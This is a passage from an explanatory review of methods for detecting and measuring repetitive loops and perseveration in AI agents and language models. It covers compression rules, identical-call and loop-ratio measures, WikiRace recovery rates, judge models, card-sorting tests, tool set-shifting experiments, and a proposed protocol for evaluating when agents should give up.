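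The rule caught 736 of 749 looped pages and wrongly flagged 51 of about 40,000 normal ones. These figures somewhat overstate its accuracy, since van Strien chose the thresholds on the same pages. On 7,650 outputs from other documents, it caught 392 of 412 loops and raised 75 false alarms, so about one flag in six was wrong. The rule can mistake tables with rows of empty cells and the dotted lines in an index for loops, because they compress just as well. It can also miss a loop that counts upwards, because the number changes on every line.

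A cruder rule flags every output that reaches the length limit. This worked almost as well on the book pages, because the limits were far above the length of a real page. But in a set of historical newspapers, fewer than half of the 190 pages that reached the 16,384-token limit were loops. The others were dense pages with more text than the limit allowed. This matters because a cut-off page needs a higher limit, while a looped page needs another attempt or another model.

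### Identical calls and stalled reasoning

An agent's actions are easier to compare than its prose, because each tool call has a name and definite arguments. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests that government AI institutes and offices from eight countries and the European Commission ran together. In the cybersecurity part, two unnamed models, E and F, worked on puzzles whose solution is a hidden string. An agent counted as repetitive if it called the same tool with identical arguments on three or more consecutive turns. This happened in 12.4% of Model F's runs and 28.9% of Model E's.

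Three identical calls can be sensible, although Seah and colleagues interpret such repetition as an inability to process feedback. Their example is an agent that typed "HEAD NORTH" three times, but in a text game that command could take the player somewhere new each time. An agent checking on a slow job also has good reason to repeat a call. The rule has the opposite problem too, because an agent that alternates between two useless commands never triggers it.

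A second rule looked for stalled reasoning by comparing the text an agent wrote before consecutive actions. If the comparison uses words, the similarity is

similarity = distinct words in both texts / distinct words in either text

Suppose the coding agent writes "I will try to install the package again" and then "I will try to install the package now". The sentences share seven of nine distinct words, so their similarity is 78%, just above the threshold of 75%. If the second sentence is instead "Let me attempt the installation once more", the only shared word is "the" and the similarity falls to 7%, although the plan is the same.

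The rule flagged 3.6% of Model F's runs and 55.3% of Model E's. Model E therefore looks about twice as repetitive as Model F when measured by actions and 15 times as repetitive when measured by reasoning. Part of the larger gap may be due to style, since a model that starts every step with the same stock phrases will score high even when its plans differ. Run length also affects the score. With the standard prompt, failed runs averaged 133 messages and successful ones 28, so an agent that fails more often has many more chances to match its own earlier text.

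In one flagged run, Model E wrote on consecutive turns that it was giving up because the system did not respond to its tool calls. Both times it tried to call a tool named "give_up", but the run continued. The similarity rule counts this as stalled reasoning, but the agent had already decided to stop. Either it made the call incorrectly or the harness failed to act on it.

### Revisited states

Comparing the situations an agent reaches can catch loops that span several different actions. The loop ratio in *TIDE* (2026), a method for diagnosing agents from their recorded runs, is based on this idea. Whenever an agent returns to an earlier state, the actions it took in between form a cycle. A single action that changes nothing is also a cycle. A cycle counts as a loop only if it immediately repeats the one before:

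loop ratio = actions in repeated cycles / all actions

The coding agent's ten install commands changed nothing, and nine of them repeated the one before, so its loop ratio is 90%. An agent that walks into a dead end, comes back and tries another path has a loop ratio of zero.

The next table shows results for six models on FrozenLake, a game in which the agent has to cross a grid without falling into a hole.

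| Model | Tasks solved | Loop ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 0.2% |
| GLM-4-32B | 67% | 5.1% |
| Phi-4 | 66% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 61% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 59% | 32.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12% | 5.4% |

GLM-4-32B and Phi-4 solved almost the same number of tasks, but Phi-4 spent nearly five times as large a share of its actions in loops, a difference that success rates alone would not show. Llama-3.1-8B rarely looped but still failed most of the time, so a low loop ratio does not indicate skill.

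*TIDE* also scores how early in a run agents solve their tasks. On FrozenLake, tasks with higher loop ratios had lower scores in all four models examined, and the paper concludes that avoiding loops is necessary for improving during a run. The correlation does not establish this, because a task that is too hard for a model can cause both the loops and the failure. In a simulated online shop, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a higher loop ratio than Ministral-3-14B (36.7% against 4.0%), yet it solved about as many tasks and tended to solve them sooner. Larger models did not always loop less, as the two Qwen models in the table show.

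The measure depends on when two states count as the same. *TIDE* requires an exact match for text. For screenshots, it converts each image to a list of numbers and requires a similarity of at least 0.999. In one set of desktop tasks, clicks made up about half of the looping actions for four of five agents. The paper suggests that these agents had trouble locating the buttons they wanted, which would mean the loops came from a lack of skill.

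### Looping and recovering

An agent that gets into a loop may still get out. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) measures looping and recovery separately in a game where a model has 30 steps to get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. At each step, the model sees up to 50 links and a list of the pages it has visited. A game contains a loop if the model visits any page more than once. The recovery rate is the share of games with loops that the model still wins.

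On the medium difficulty level, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B both looped in 73% of games. Kimi K2 recovered in 29% of them and Llama in 17%, a difference that a loop count alone would not show.

This definition of a loop is broad, since going back once from a dead end is enough. It also makes looping and losing almost the same thing, because a model that wanders for 30 steps without finding the target will nearly always revisit a page. Gemini 3 looped in 13% of the easy games and recovered in 62% of those. If it won every game without a revisit, its success rate would be

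87% + 0.62 × 13% = 95%

which is the rate it achieved. Across models, each additional percentage point of looping went with about one point less success. Given the definition, this is weak evidence that the loops caused the failures.

Recovery is therefore the more useful figure, and the best rate on the hard level was only 12%, for Claude Opus 4.5. (The paper's main text gives 1%, but only 12% fits the model's overall success rate of 18%.) A third measure, the number of visits to the most visited page, distinguishes a brief detour from a long loop. GPT-5 Nano averaged 7.1 such visits in hard games.

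Ziomek and colleagues also read 18 games by Gemini 3 and 18 by Claude Opus 4.5, and found loops in about two thirds of them. In nearly all of these, the model wrote that it had come back to the same page, but often kept alternating between neighbouring pages. In one game, Gemini 3 went from "Parthenon" to "Athens" twice before it wrote that it was stuck, chose "Ephesus" and won.

If a model writes that it is going in circles and then continues, it may not be acting against its own judgement, because it may not know a better link and the game had no option to give up. The game tests whether a model can change its approach, which is only one part of disengagement.

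### Repeated intent

Rules based on matching disagree about quite ordinary behaviour, as these examples show.

| Behaviour | Three identical calls | Loop ratio | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resending one failing command ten times | Flagged | Flagged | Loop |
| Resending it with a different irrelevant option each time | Missed | Missed | Loop |
| Alternating between two web pages | Missed | Flagged | Loop, if nothing is gained |
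| Asking ten times whether a slow job has finished | Flagged | Flagged, unless the state includes the job's progress | Not a loop |

To get all four right, an evaluator has to know what the agent was trying to do and whether it was making progress. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a judge model for this. Their system, AgentScope, first summarises the purpose, action and result of every step. The judge then compares two neighbouring groups of steps, such as steps 3–4 and steps 5–6, and decides whether the later group repeats the earlier one without visible progress. The coding agent would fail this test even if it reworded its command every time.

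The method is slow because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidate groups. In a sample of 20 transcripts, the loop check took about 85 seconds, longer than any of AgentScope's other checks.

Judge models also make many mistakes. Bi and colleagues planted faults in 303 transcripts of successful runs. When GPT-5.1 read a whole transcript at once, it identified the exact step at fault in only 3.6% of cases. With AgentScope's summaries and separate checks, it did so in 31.4%. Loops were one of the ten kinds of fault covered, but these rates are low enough that people should check a sample of any judge's verdicts. Classifiers that read hidden states can warn of some loops before the wording repeats, but only evaluators with access to the model's internals can use them.

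A single decision is easier to judge. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) freezes an agent's context just before a point where agents tend to go wrong and asks a model for the next action. Some snapshots contain repeated actions that the agent should abandon, and others set a goal that is impossible in the environment. A judge model then assesses the action using instructions written for that type of situation.

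Every model gets the same history, so differences between models cannot come from luck earlier in the run. An evaluator can also vary the history, for example by taking one snapshot after the third repetition of an action and another after the sixth. If a model leaves the loop after three repetitions but not after six, the repeated text is probably helping to keep it in the loop.

A snapshot tests whether a model continues a loop it is given, not whether it would get into one. Mahaut and Franzon found that the two can involve different internal activity. Snapshots therefore work best alongside full runs.

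### Card sorting and reversal learning

Card-sorting and reversal tasks suit evaluations because the evaluator knows exactly when the old response stopped working. Researchers have given several such tasks to language models, with conflicting results.

*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found that every model tested was substantially less accurate than people on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. People made fewer perseverative errors once they had worked out a new rule, but the models did not make fewer with more exposure to it. However, *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) reports that models that can process images matched people on the same test.

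*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found more perseverative errors than other errors in every version of its card-sorting test. A model can make mostly perseverative errors without being stuck. With three possible rules, even an ideal player follows the old rule once after each change, because nothing has yet shown that it is wrong. The player then guesses between the other two rules and is wrong half the time. If we ignore cards that fit more than one rule, an ideal player averages one perseverative error and half an error of another kind per rule change.

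A better measure leaves out the unavoidable error. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, count a response as perseverative only if it follows a rule that feedback has already eliminated since the last change:

perseverative rate = turns following an eliminated rule / turns with at least one eliminated rule

Suppose the rule has just changed from colour to number. A player sorts by colour, then by shape, then by colour again, and hears "wrong" each time. The first response does not count, because the player had not yet received feedback under the new rule. Of the other two, only the return to colour is perseverative, so the rate is 50%.

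Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 11 people. When the cards were described in text, the best models did as well as the people or better. Weaker models had trouble with images, but most of their errors came after they had found the right rule. They either drifted away from it or went back to a rule they had seen fail. A model that never stopped using the old rule could get the same total score, so the total does not show which problem a model has.

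There is less evidence on reversal learning. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. When the two options' 80:20 odds swapped after 50 trials, Centaur moved away from the originally better option only weakly on average, and in some runs it did not adjust at all. Its training data had included a similar task with several reversals. The study measured how often Centaur chose the originally better option, which cannot distinguish slow learning from choice stickiness. Fitting models like those of Kanen and colleagues to Centaur's choices could separate the two.

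### Card sorting with tools

An agent with several tools for the same job can face this kind of hidden change when one service stops working. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents three groups of scheduling tools that differed only in name and description. Only one group worked at a time. Calls to the others returned a bare failure message, and the working group changed without notice. At each later change point, Ye copied the run and continued it in three ways: switching to a group that had worked before, switching to one that had never worked, and keeping the same group.

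The table covers the 25 turns after the first such branching point and shows the share of turns on which agents did not call the working group. The last column gives the share of all these 25-turn periods in which an agent used the same combination of groups on every turn that involved any group.

| Model | Working group unchanged | Switched to a new group | Same combination throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
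| MiMo-V2.5 | 0% | 39% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19% | 57% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 13% | 9% |

In the control runs, where nothing changed, Gemini still missed the working group on 19% of turns, so the change accounts for only about 38 percentage points of its 57% miss rate.

Ye counts a return to the previous group as perseverative only if the agent had settled on that group before the group stopped working. DeepSeek, for instance, often chose a group early in the run and kept to it. If that group was never the right one, the agent had failed to explore rather than perseverated.

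GPT-5.5 mostly avoided the problem by calling several groups at once. It completed 87% of turns after the switch to a new group, but wasted many of its calls. It averaged only 0.14 on Ye's stricter score, which multiplies together the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. When Ye told the agents to reuse whichever tool had last succeeded and to change groups after a failure, GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. MiMo and Gemini hardly improved. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could evidently switch but did not do so by default, while the other two may lack the skill or need a different prompt.

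### Temperature and broken tasks

A loop rate measured at one temperature can mislead, since greedy decoding makes many models loop far more than they would in normal use. Raising the temperature does not necessarily give a better picture of what an agent can do. When Seah and colleagues raised Model E's temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, it made 142% more distinct tool calls but solved fewer puzzles, and its average score fell by 39%. An evaluation that measured only variety would have favored the higher temperature.

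Faults in the test environment are harder to notice. Both models failed one puzzle in the joint exercise on all ten attempts. A transcript showed an agent trying to download a file that its virtual machine could not reach, though the file opened normally in a web browser. In another puzzle, the instructions misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed runs and 13% of Model E's.

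These faults also make the loops harder to interpret. A judge model labelled both agents as repetitive or fixated on one approach much more often on hard puzzles than on easy ones. It also found internet access problems in almost all of the roughly 40 hard puzzles but in very few of the easy ones. The agents may have repeated themselves because the puzzles were difficult, because the network was broken, or both. Many of the affected puzzles could still be solved another way, so the faults do not fully excuse the agents. Even so, the loop rates should not be treated as a measure of persistence alone.

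### A protocol for measuring disengagement

None of these tests measures everything an evaluator needs to know about disengagement. The following protocol combines their methods and has no results of its own.

1. Pair each solvable task with a similar one that cannot succeed. In one version, the package name is misspelt. In the other, the package no longer exists, and the correct response is to say so and stop.
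2. Add tasks in which retrying is right, such as a server that answers half of all requests. These show how often the loop measures raise false alarms.
3. Give the agent a command for reporting failure, and check beforehand that the agent can use it and that the harness obeys it.
4. Have a person complete every solvable task in the same environment the agent will use, and repair or remove any with unintended faults.
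5. Run the tasks at several temperatures, including the one used in deployment, with output limits well above the length of a normal run.
6. Search for loops with the cheap rules, then use a judge model on the remaining runs. Have people check a sample of both the flagged and the unflagged runs.
7. Record the onset, length, recovery and cost of every confirmed loop.

For the coding agent's ten commands, the record would look like this:

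| Measure | Definition | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The first repeated attempt after feedback had made it useless | Command 2 |
| Length | Actions from the onset until the agent changes approach, stops or runs out of budget | 9 |
| Recovery | Whether the agent then finishes the task or correctly reports failure | No |
| Cost | Tokens, time or money spent from the onset to the end of the loop | 90% of its commands |

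Onset is easy to identify here because the first error message explained the problem. When an error might be temporary, the evaluator needs a standard for how many attempts are reasonable. Suppose again that a tool is equally likely to be permanently broken or to work on 30% of attempts, that the agent knows these odds, and that a success is worth the effort of 100 attempts. Trying again is worthwhile as long as the chance of success is above 1%. That chance is 1.2% after nine failures and 0.8% after ten, so the agent should stop after the tenth. If the tool does work, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 97% of the time. An agent that makes 30 attempts on a broken tool has wasted 20, while one that always quits after three will miss about a third of the successes it could have had with a working tool.

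Evaluators should report results for solvable and unsolvable tasks separately, and how often an agent gets both the solvable and unsolvable versions of the same task right. An agent that always gave up immediately would get every unsolvable task right, and one that never gave up could do well on the solvable tasks.

Detecting rare loops takes many runs. A loop that occurs in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 runs, and a 5% chance of not appearing in 300. Once a loop appears, developers can study it more efficiently by starting more runs from a snapshot taken just before it began. They can also change the context or offer the agent a way out in these runs to begin to identify the cause.
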